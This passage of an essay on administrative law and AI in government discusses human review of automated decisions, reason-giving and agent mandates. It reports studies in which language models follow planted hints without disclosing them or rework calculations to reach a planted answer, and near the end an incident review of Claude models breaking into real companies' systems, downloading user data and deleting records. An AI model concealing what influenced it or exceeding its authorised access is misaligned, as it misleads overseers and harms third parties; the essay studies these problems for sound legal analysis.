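Most of the financial ruin nevertheless seems to have come from how officials and judges interpreted the law. A proportionate rule would have left many families with small bills instead of ruinous debts, even with the discriminatory model still running. Removing only the model would have spared some families a check, but the rest would have owed just as much. How many parents each cause affected is harder to establish, because the government's compensation figures do not separate parents selected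 by the model from those selected by officials.

### What a human decision-maker would have needed

Requiring only that a human decide would have changed little. An official reviewed the applications that the model flagged, so the tax authority could have argued that its decisions were not "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a court had called that review a token gesture, the authority could have given officials a full day for each file. An official would still have had to demand €32,400 from the mother who was €900 short, even after spending a day on her case.

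She needed the legal power to ask for less. Dutch judges have since applied a stricter proportionality test to how public bodies use their discretion. In February 2022 the Council of State's judicial division ruled that courts may ask whether a measure is suitable for its purpose, whether a milder one would do, and whether the result is fair to the person affected. Reclaiming €32,400 might well deter careless claims, but reclaiming €810 would recover all the money the mother should not have had. Making her homeless over the difference would be hard to defend.

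The test is narrower where a statute leaves no discretion. The division ruled in March 2023 that Article 120 still prevents judges from striking down an Act of Parliament as disproportionate, but that they may decline to apply it in a particular case if special circumstances arise that the legislature did not take into account. Parliament could therefore still impose an all-or-nothing rule if it did so knowingly.

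Officials' discretion alone might not have been enough. The tax authority's managers wanted to recover money and could easily have told staff never to reduce a debt. Parents also needed to know why the authority had picked them, and needed judges who would ask whether officials had used their discretion.

An AI agent in the heating grant office would raise the same problem if its instructions treated a late form as a reason to reclaim ten years of grants. A caseworker who had to follow those instructions could check each case carefully and still approve a £3,000 demand every time. Disproportion is sometimes easy to measure, as when the Dutch mother was €300 short each year and had to repay €10,800, a ratio of 36 to 1. The office could make the agent hold any demand for more than twice the sum in error and send it to an official with the power to reduce it. The ratio wouldn't capture harms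 that don't appear in the accounts, such as the effect on the debtor's children, so claimants would also need a way to tell the official about those before the office took any money.

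## Whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Suppose the heating grant office gives its caseworkers the power that the Dutch officials lacked, to change any outcome they think is wrong. They still have to notice the AI agent's mistakes. Both the test for "solely" automated decisions in Article 22 and the view that a machine is only the official's tool rely on people noticing such mistakes. Experiments and field studies suggest that people do this unreliably, although they do better when they have information about the case that didn't come from the machine.

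### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

The EU's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which leads people to check a machine's output less carefully. A caseworker might approve Mrs Ahmed's refusal even though a letter in her file contradicts the agent's account of her pension. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The caseworker might also never consider the illness of Mr Novak's wife because the agent did not flag it, which is an error of omission.

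Many laws assume that reviewers will avoid both. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials are free to depart from a machine's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect.

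In one of Green's examples, London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

An override is not necessarily a mistake, because a judge who detains someone despite a low score may accept less risk than the algorithm's designers did. The racial difference is much harder to defend, and it shows that reviewers who are free to disagree with a machine can bring their own prejudice into the decision.

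### What the experiments found

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on whether people follow an algorithm's advice when other evidence conflicts with it. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, which some believed came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. But participants in the second showed selective adherence to advice that fit a stereotype. They were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

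The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways. The absence of automation bias also doesn't show that people recognise bad advice, because the measure compares how they respond to an algorithm and to a human expert. Someone who believed wrong advice from both equally would show no automation bias.

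Some of the best evidence that human reviewers catch errors comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The caller's account and the family's records gave them grounds to doubt the score. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely on a machine more, while having to answer to others makes them rely on it less.

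A language model gives its advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to doubt than a number. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had just completed a course on using AI that covered its weaknesses. The doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, so bad advice lowered scores despite the training. The trial was small, and because every doctor had ChatGPT's help, it cannot show whether they would have done better without it.

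Reviewing an agent can also mean approving a series of actions. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published figures on people who use its coding agent. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving everything, which makes sense for code that a programmer can test and undo. But the figures do not measure how many mistakes they missed, and some harm from a wrong official decision cannot be undone, such as a pensioner going without heating in January.

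More accurate agents could make reviewers less vigilant. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If one in 200 of an agent's refusals is wrong instead of one in 20, caseworkers will have far fewer mistakes to catch but may miss a larger share of them.

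### Assessors who cannot change the result

In Australia's aged-care system, an assessor can notice a mistake and be unable to correct it. The assessor examines an older person who needs help at home and enters the findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets how much support the person gets and how urgently. Assessors could overrule the tool until 1 November 2025. The government decided to remove that power in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to Senate inquiry evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

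Someone who disagrees with the result can ask for a review, but Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, explains that the reviewer can only reassess the person and enter the information into the tool again. The review can take up to 90 days, and it helps if the first assessor recorded something incorrectly, but not if the tool gives a bad answer to accurate information. Chaney adds that in the disability insurance scheme, which was expected to adopt a similar tool, even the tribunal could only order a new assessment and another run of the program.

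On 9 February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). Rae replied that the algorithm did not replace assessors' input (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors*, 2026). That was literally true, because assessors still supply the information, but Ryan's complaint was that they no longer control the outcome.

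Criticism grew over the following months. In *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, the opposition politician Webster says officials confirmed to a Senate hearing that the tool had not been trialled live before it was introduced. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had treated as acceptable.

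These cases are troubling, but they don't show how often the tool is wrong. The government cited the low rate of formal reviews, according to HelloCare (2026), while Webster cited an almost sixfold rise in review requests in a year. Both could be right, since if requests rose from one in every 1,000 assessments to six, the rate would still be low. Neither figure measures mistakes, because a frail person has little reason to request a review that will run the same program again.

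The Senate passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool when they think it has underestimated someone's needs or priority. The Labor government opposed it. Rae instead promised a new form of human oversight for contested decisions, to be developed over the winter (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government also added a way to escalate disputed results, which Liao describes as less than a full override (*Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*).

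On 26 October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes reports that the government expects to start a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. A Senate committee went further in its interim report, calling for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

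The Senate's bill addresses only results that are too low, not those that are too generous. That seems a reasonable choice when the alternative is leaving someone without care. But removing the override also deprived the department of a record of when trained assessors thought the tool was wrong. It could restore that record with little extra work by asking assessors to write down their own classification before they see the tool's, even if the tool's result still stands.

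### What officials must find out about the machine

English law already requires officials to inform themselves before they decide. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary lost the case because he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

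Samiul Huq argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that the same duty applies to officials who rely on AI. They should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case, and should inquire further the more they rely on it. This would fill a gap in British data protection law, because the safeguards in Article 22C do not apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the decision.

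Under Huq's approach, the heating grant office would need to know how the agent deals with unclear guidance before relying on the agent's refusals. A caseworker could not find this out from Mrs Ahmed's file, however long she spent on it. The office would have to test the agent on many files and tell the caseworker where it tends to go wrong.

The duty is fairly easy to satisfy, though. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that public bodies mainly decide for themselves how much to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable public body could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether this test is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because a system's reliability may be so important that ignoring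 it would be irrational.

Judges could adopt Huq's solution without inventing a new test, and it would probably catch an office that had never tested its agent. But an office with a short, reassuring report from the supplier might pass. The argument is stronger for Mr Novak's waiver, because the Court of Appeal held in *Balajigari* (2019) that having the relevant information matters more when an official has wide discretion.

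### Checking an answer against the machine's own data

California has tried to specify what a reviewer must do. On 30 September 2026 its governor signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human reviewer corroborate its output, and may not use any output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

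The bill became weaker as it went through the legislature. An early version applied whenever an employer used a system to "assist" in such a decision, and required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A later version kept the investigation but applied only to employers who relied primarily on the system, according to another analysis for the Legislature. The bill that passed lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the data that produced the output "or other relevant supporting information", according to CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers.

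The word "or" could defeat the purpose. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes. A manager who checks the scanner log will find the 40 idle minutes and corroborate the recommendation, but her colleagues could have told him that she was helping someone who had fallen. Likewise, a Robodebt official who checked an averaged income against the yearly total it was calculated from would have confirmed every false debt.

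The reviewer may also take the blame when an automated system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, cited by SmarterArticles, calls a person who absorbs responsibility in this way a "moral crumple zone". The manager who signed the dismissal could be blamed for it, although someone else chose the 40-minute limit.

The worker's remedies are limited too. Her employer must give her written notice afterwards, and she can ask for a description of the data about her. But she cannot sue under SB 947, and the state can fine her employer at most $500 per violation. The law still lists useful sources for a careful employer to check, including personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews. A stricter law would require the employer to check at least one source that the system had not used.

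### The dispute over Homeland Security

In the United States, human review can also determine which safeguards a system needs. Memorandum M-25-21 requires its high-impact safeguards only for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision. The Department of Homeland Security has declared that several tools presumed to be high-impact under the memorandum do not qualify, saying that it does not rely fully on their output.

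Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that people cannot judge independently of an AI output they have already seen. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the Trump administration. One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower made by Anduril, which scans the border and alerts officers when it detects what is probably a person. DHS says the tower "merely alerts" officers to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that the tower determines where armed officers go, because they cannot watch the whole border.

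People can sometimes judge independently after seeing an AI's output, so human review can be worthwhile and Froude's general claim goes too far. The hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores. A border officer can see from the camera image that the tower has labeled a cow as a person. After stopping someone, the officer can also ask questions and check documents, so an arrest may rest mostly on what the officer learned.

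But the department's test is looser than the memorandum's. The phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one, so an output could qualify even if the department does not rely on it entirely. The officer's review also comes after the tower has flagged someone. As with the Dutch risk model, a person can examine each selected case fairly without correcting a bias in the selection. The department could strengthen its argument by publishing how often officers reject an alert and how often they stop someone who turns out to have done nothing wrong.

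### A test with planted mistakes

A heating grant office that wanted its review to count would let caseworkers overturn a refusal without a supervisor's permission. The office would warn them about the agent's known weaknesses, such as handling pension lump sums, and give them the original letters as well as the agent's summary. It would have them review only the proposed refusals, to give them about 25 minutes for each. It would then need to measure whether these steps worked.

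The share of refusals that caseworkers overturn can be a misleading measure of how well they catch errors. Suppose again that 2,000 of the 40,000 refusals are wrong. In one office, caseworkers overturn 60% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones. In another, they overturn 7.75% of all refusals at random. Both offices overturn 3,100 refusals, but the first corrects 1,200 of the wrong ones and the second about 155.

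| | Careful office | Random office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals overturned | 1,200 | 155 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 1,900 | 2,945 |
| Override rate | 7.75% | 7.75% |

The two offices report the same override rate, but only one has reviewers who can tell a correct refusal from a wrong one. The important measure is the gap between the share of wrong refusals that reviewers overturn and the share of correct ones they overturn. This gap is 55 percentage points in the careful office and zero in the office where reviewers overturn refusals at random.

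To measure this gap, the office must know some of the right answers in advance. Airport security services solve a similar problem by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. The office could mix 200 wrong refusals and 200 correct ones into the caseworkers' ordinary files, using old claims that a tribunal or a panel of lawyers had already settled. If caseworkers caught 60% of the wrong refusals, the office could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 53% and 67%.

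A proper experiment would randomly assign caseworkers to see the agent's recommendation from the start, to write down their own decision before seeing it, or to work without the agent. It would also vary the time allowed, and repeat the test after six months to see whether people had become complacent. Green would require public bodies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a system, and would let the public review and reject their case for it.

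If caseworkers who saw the recommendation still caught most of the planted mistakes after six months, and overturned few correct refusals, it would be reasonable to treat the decisions as theirs. If they overturned hardly more wrong refusals than correct ones, even with 25 minutes per file, their signatures should not exempt the system from Article 22 or from the high-impact rules. The office would then do better to spend the £600,000 cost of their review on testing the agent.

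The result might well differ by type of mistake. Caseworkers could be good at spotting a wrong date of birth but often miss that the agent had followed the harsher of two passages of guidance. The office could then keep human review for mistakes like the wrong date and clarify the guidance to settle which passage applies.

Mr Novak's waiver is harder to test because it has no single correct answer. But the testers could delete his wife's illness from the agent's summary, leave his letter in the file, and count how many caseworkers mention the illness.

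## Whether the reasons an AI gives are the reasons it acted on

A caseworker who checks an agent's refusal will normally start with the agent's explanation. If the agent writes that a pension lump sum took Mrs Ahmed over the income limit, the caseworker will check the lump sum. The caseworker has no reason to investigate anything the agent left out, such as the effect of Mrs Ahmed's surname or of a sentence in the prompt about keeping costs down. Mrs Ahmed and any judge who hears her case also depend on the reasons they receive.

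In experiments, language models often leave out something that changed their answer. How much this matters in law depends on what reasons are for.

### What a statement of reasons is for

Mrs Ahmed needs reasons to decide whether to appeal. If she learns that the office counted a lump sum as income, she can ask an adviser whether that was right. If she learns that her regular pension alone puts her over the limit, she can decide not to appeal.

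In judicial review, a judge needs the office's reasons to check whether it acted lawfully, because an unlawful ground is hard to find unless somebody writes it down.

Having to write reasons also disciplines the person who decides. American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify a conclusion on paper, find that the argument fails and change their minds. A caseworker who wants to refuse Mr Novak's waiver has to address his wife's illness in writing, and may find no good reason to give.

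A language model weakens this discipline because it can write a competent letter for either result. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay from the Harvard Journal on Legislation, quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking". It also warns that models tend to produce weak but arguable justifications when users ask for them, even indirectly.

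### Car safety, share deals and teaching posts

In 1981 the American road safety regulator dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It expected manufacturers to choose automatic belts that people could easily detach, so it doubted the rule would do much good. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found this reasoning inadequate, partly because the regulator had never considered simply requiring airbags. A public body must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignore an important aspect of the problem.

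*SEC v Chenery* (1943) prevents a public body from defending a decision in court with reasons it did not rely on when it decided. Managers of a company had bought its shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission relied on old court rulings about managers' duties, which the Supreme Court thought did not support the refusal. The Commission then defended the refusal by citing its experience with reorganisations, but the Court would judge the decision only on its original grounds. The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time based on that experience, and the Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

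Neither case requires a judge to find out what was in an official's mind. Courts ordinarily accept the reasons in the record, but they make an exception for pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a census question about citizenship because the government's stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, seemed "contrived". Arvind Salem, writing in The Regulatory Review, sees a similar problem with AI, since a model's stated reason may not be its actual one. But pretext usually involves someone hiding the true reason, while a model can produce a false one without anyone intending to mislead.

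A correct stated reason can justify an AI agent's decision, whatever caused it, when the question has one clear answer. A claimant aged 64 gets nothing under the Heating Grant Act, and a judge can check her age on her birth certificate. A correct reason is a much weaker justification when the guidance conflicts or the office has discretion. The agent could follow the harsher passage of guidance for Mrs Ahmed and the more lenient one for a Mrs Adams, and cite real guidance in both letters. Someone would have to find out what caused the difference to know whether the agent had discriminated.

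Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has set a stricter standard for software. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts, and some teachers sent to distant provinces could not find out why. In April 2019 (ruling 2270), the court held that the algorithm was a legal rule in mathematical form and therefore had to be "knowable". People must be able to learn who wrote it, how they developed it, what data it uses and how it sets priorities, in terms that a citizen or judge can follow. In December (ruling 8472), the court added that a supplier's trade secrets do not justify withholding this information, and that a person must be able to check the result and reject it.

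This standard suits a program that assigns teachers, because its rule exists before any teacher applies. But if the guidance on lump sums contradicts itself, nobody can write down in advance what rule an agent will follow. An Italian court might conclude that a public body is not allowed to use such an agent to decide cases. Or it might accept a full account of how the agent handled each case, which would be useful only if it were true. EU data protection law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to them, which raises the same problem.

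### The planted hint

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model can give a right answer with an invented explanation.

Researchers cannot directly observe everything that influenced a model's answer, so they add a known influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to that option, Young took the hint to be the cause and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

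Researchers at Anthropic ran an earlier version of this test in 2025. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young. His own study covered 12 models that anyone can download and produced 10,276 switched answers. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

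These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, his criteria for an acknowledgement may have been broader, and the model may have changed between the studies. Even on the same 10,276 answers, two automated methods of judging gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. A public body therefore could not rely on a supplier's published score, and would have to test the agent on the kind of files the body handles.

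How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The lower figure is worrying for an office that uses an agent to reconsider its own decisions. The agent might see the earlier refusal in Mrs Ahmed's file, repeat it, and explain the result as though it had looked at her claim afresh.

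Claimants would normally receive only the final letter, which may leave out more than the reasoning does. Using a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A more innocent explanation is that he asked them to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most things. Either way, an office that keeps only the letters will lose much of the evidence about how its agent reached its decisions.

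### What a model has to write down

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to check a 2025 claim by Emmons and colleagues about when a model can hide an influence. A model can copy an answer given as a hint without mentioning the hint. But if following the hint takes a calculation that the model can only do in writing, the calculation should appear in its reasoning.

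In the simple version, the researchers put a wrong answer in a label next to the question. All eleven models chose that answer more often with the label than without it, and often did not mention the label. For the least affected models, the rate of choosing that answer without mentioning the label was 3 percentage points higher than the rate of choosing it when there was no label. For GPT-5.5, it was 38 points higher.

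In the harder version, a model had to work out which answer the hint pointed to. One hint was (X + D) mod 4, where X was 23, D was 3 and option A counted as 0. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint pointed to option C. With hints like this, unacknowledged hint-following fell close to the no-hint rate for most models. GPT-5.5's excess over that rate dropped from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always disclosed it.

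When a task needs many steps, such as reconciling three tax records, an agent will probably leave reasoning that an auditor can follow. But many of the influences that administrative law prohibits are simple. A model can respond to a surname, an earlier refusal or a sentence about costs without any calculation, so an auditor who reads its reasoning could miss these influences.

How a company trains a model affects what the model discloses. Dhoot and colleagues examined versions of OLMo-3 that its developers published from successive stages of training. After training on example answers, the model often wrote that the planted answer contradicted its own calculation, but gave the planted answer anyway. In one case it wrote, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why".

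The next stage trained the model on comparisons between better and worse answers. It then followed the hint in 15% of cases, down from 19%, but when it did, it failed to acknowledge the hint 57% of the time, up from 43%. It tended to rework its calculation until it reached the planted answer, then present the result as its own, as an official who knows what the minister wants might do. The researchers studied only one family of models this way, so other companies' training may have different effects.

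Developers can also train models to disclose what influenced their answers. In one experiment, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the hints even when they were wrong, but it seldom mentioned them. Four modified training methods made it mention them much more often. A ministry buying an agent could therefore require disclosure in the contract and test for it before paying.

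An agent can also fail to mention that something went wrong. Suppose the heating grant agent cannot open a letter from Mrs Ahmed's pension provider and guesses what the lump sum was for. If it writes a confident refusal without mentioning the unopened letter, neither she nor the caseworker will know to look for it. Telling the agent to report every failed step would take very little effort, but the office would still need to check that it did.

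### Officials rationalise too

People are also bad at identifying what influenced them. In a well-known study similar to a planted-hint test, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they chose based on quality, and almost all of them denied that position had mattered.

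Caputo cites Nisbett and Wilson to argue that an official who denies a disability claim may not know why she did so. The law makes her document her reasoning because nobody can examine it directly. Caputo says this requirement holds officials to account for what they say they did, and that experienced officials learn to write records that will survive review whatever their real reasoning was.

Caputo argues that models may become easier to inspect than people. Researchers can measure the activity inside a model while it works, and interpretability research tries to establish what it means. In future, an auditor might be able to tell whether a model considered an objection from the public or was producing a pretext. Caputo acknowledges that current techniques give limited insight into large models.

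Some recent results support this hope. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are tools that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as another AI model that read all of it. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than that second model. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the hint. A benefits office would first have to suspect a particular influence, and a supplier that runs the model on its own computers may not give the office access to the model's internal activity.

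In The Regulatory Review, Salem rejects the comparison with officials. He argues that courts accept human reasons they cannot verify because government cannot do without people, but it can do without AI. Officials also swear an oath, and whistleblower protections make it safer for them to be candid. These safeguards are real, but similar ones did not stop Australian officials from misleading the Ombudsman about Robodebt. The argument from necessity is also less decisive than Salem suggests, because whether an office with 400,000 claims can do without AI depends on how many caseworkers it can afford.

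Even without advances in interpretability, an office can run an agent on the same file as often as it likes, whereas an official cannot decide a claim a second time with no memory of the first.

### AI in rulemaking, and the humanities grants

The duty to give reasons also applies when a public body writes regulations, and American officials plan to use AI for this. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed using a language model to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The Transportation Department has reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*.

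Public bodies also use AI to process public comments on proposed rules. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that labels commenters as supporting, opposing or neutral. The Transportation Department uses agentic AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with such tools.

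Under American law, a public body must respond to significant comments on a rule it proposes, and a tool that labels comments can hide an objection even when the label is correct. Suppose a haulage company supports a new rule on brakes but points out that the cost estimate omits older lorries. If the tool labels the company a supporter, the label is accurate, but the regulator may never see the objection. A court could then hold, as in *State Farm*, that the regulator failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.

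The essay advises against using a model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing it. A lawyer can check whether a model has read one case correctly, but will struggle to check its conclusion that a rule is consistent with every relevant precedent. The essay suggests testing a tool that summarizes public comments by running it on a past rulemaking and comparing its summary with the one staff wrote at the time. This would show how often the tool misses an important objection, provided the staff found them all.

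A federal court has ruled in a case where officials adopted a chatbot's reasons. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon in Manhattan held that the Trump administration had acted unconstitutionally when it cancelled more than $100 million in humanities grants, and that DOGE had no authority to end them. ChatGPT had supplied rationales that contributed to the decisions. According to the Miami Herald, McMahon found no evidence that DOGE employees had meaningfully reviewed whether these rationales "made sense". She wrote that "one cannot treat ChatGPT and the government as distinct actors for constitutional purposes".

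On this approach, a public body that adopts a model's rationale must answer for it as its own. That fits *Chenery*, because the rationale becomes part of the grounds on which a court judges the decision. But adopting the rationale does not show that it led the model to its answer. The ruling also would not protect a careful office that lacked legal power, since DOGE would have had no authority to end the grants even if the model's reasons had been perfectly faithful.

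### A letter, a log and a re-run

The agent's letter to Mrs Ahmed is weak evidence of why it refused her, because the agent can write fluently about a document it never opened. A caseworker who sees only the letter cannot tell whether the agent opened the document.

She can check the agent's explanation against a log. The ordinary software around the model can record every file the agent opens, search it makes, passage of guidance it retrieves, calculation it runs and step that fails. The model does not write this log, so it cannot embellish it. Caputo recommends that explanations cite specific evidence and that someone check the citations against the log. If the agent cites the pension provider's letter but the log shows that it failed to open the file, the explanation is false. But the log could show only that the agent retrieved both passages of guidance on lump sums, not why it followed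 the harsher one.

The office can investigate that by re-running the case with one fact changed. Suppose Mrs Ahmed's income is £14,100 without the lump sum and £15,200 with it. A tester copies the system as it was on the day of the refusal and disconnects the outgoing mail. Because a model's output varies by chance, the tester runs each version of the file 100 times. The results in this invented example are as follows.

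| Version of Mrs Ahmed's file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70 |
| Lump sum removed | 2 |
| Harsher passage of guidance removed | 3 |
| Surname changed to Adams | 45 |

The reason in her letter was true but incomplete. The agent almost never refused her when the lump sum was left out of her file, but it also paid her in 30 of the 100 runs on the unchanged file, so whether she got the £300 depended partly on chance.

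The agent also refused her 25 percentage points less often under the name Adams. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though ten runs of each version would have been too few for the tester to be confident. The surname apparently affected which passage of guidance the agent followed. Mrs Ahmed could never have learned this from the letter or the log, and it is her strongest ground for challenging the refusal.

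If each run costs 20p, these 400 runs cost £80. That is too much to spend on every refusal, but the office could test a random sample of 200 files for £16,000. It could also run the test whenever a claimant appeals with a plausible suspicion.

The tester has to change the fact everywhere it appears. If the lump sum disappears from the claim form but stays in the tax record, the agent may refuse the claim because the two don't match. The office also needs the same prompt, guidance and version of the model, and the supplier may withdraw that model version before the appeal unless the contract prevents it. The test covers only the influences that somebody thinks to vary, so changing the surname would not reveal that the agent was stricter with people who made spelling mistakes.

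The same method also works for discretionary decisions, which have no correct answer to compare with. Suppose the agent refuses Mr Novak's waiver and writes that it took full account of his wife's illness. A tester could rerun the case many times with the illness deleted from every document, with it left as it was, and with it made much more serious. If the agent refuses about 80 times in 100 in every version, it probably mentioned the illness without giving it any weight. His lawyer could then argue that the office had ignored an important aspect of his case, even though the letter mentions the illness.

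## Whether an AI agent can be held to a limited mandate

An AI agent could give Mrs Ahmed its true reasons and still do something to her that nobody authorised. Administrative law assumes that whoever delegates a power can define it, watch how the delegate uses it and take it back. The heating grant office would try to do all three through the agent's mandate.

Courts have long recognised that an official can misuse a power by acting outside it, using it for the wrong purpose, ignoring something relevant, applying a policy too rigidly, or passing the job to someone else. AI agents can do all of these, and software can prevent some of them much better than others.

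### Doing what nobody authorised

In 1921 an English court stopped Fulham's council from running a laundry. A statute let the council provide wash-houses where people could wash their own clothes, but it did not give the council power to wash clothes for them, even if the service was useful.

An agent can go beyond its power by using a tool for something outside its mandate. Suppose the heating grant agent is allowed to search the tax records to check applicants' incomes, but it also looks up Mrs Ahmed's daughter to see whether she could pay the heating bill. The database returns the daughter's records because it checks only that the agent has a valid login.

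Agents have made more serious mistakes of this kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional target. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's system and the name matched. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

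The model treated its ability to reach a system as permission to attack it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to limit agents, distinguishes what an agent's tools let it do from what it is authorised to do. None of the prompts in the four cases specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clearly written mandate therefore helps, even if it isn't enough.

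### Using a power for the wrong purpose

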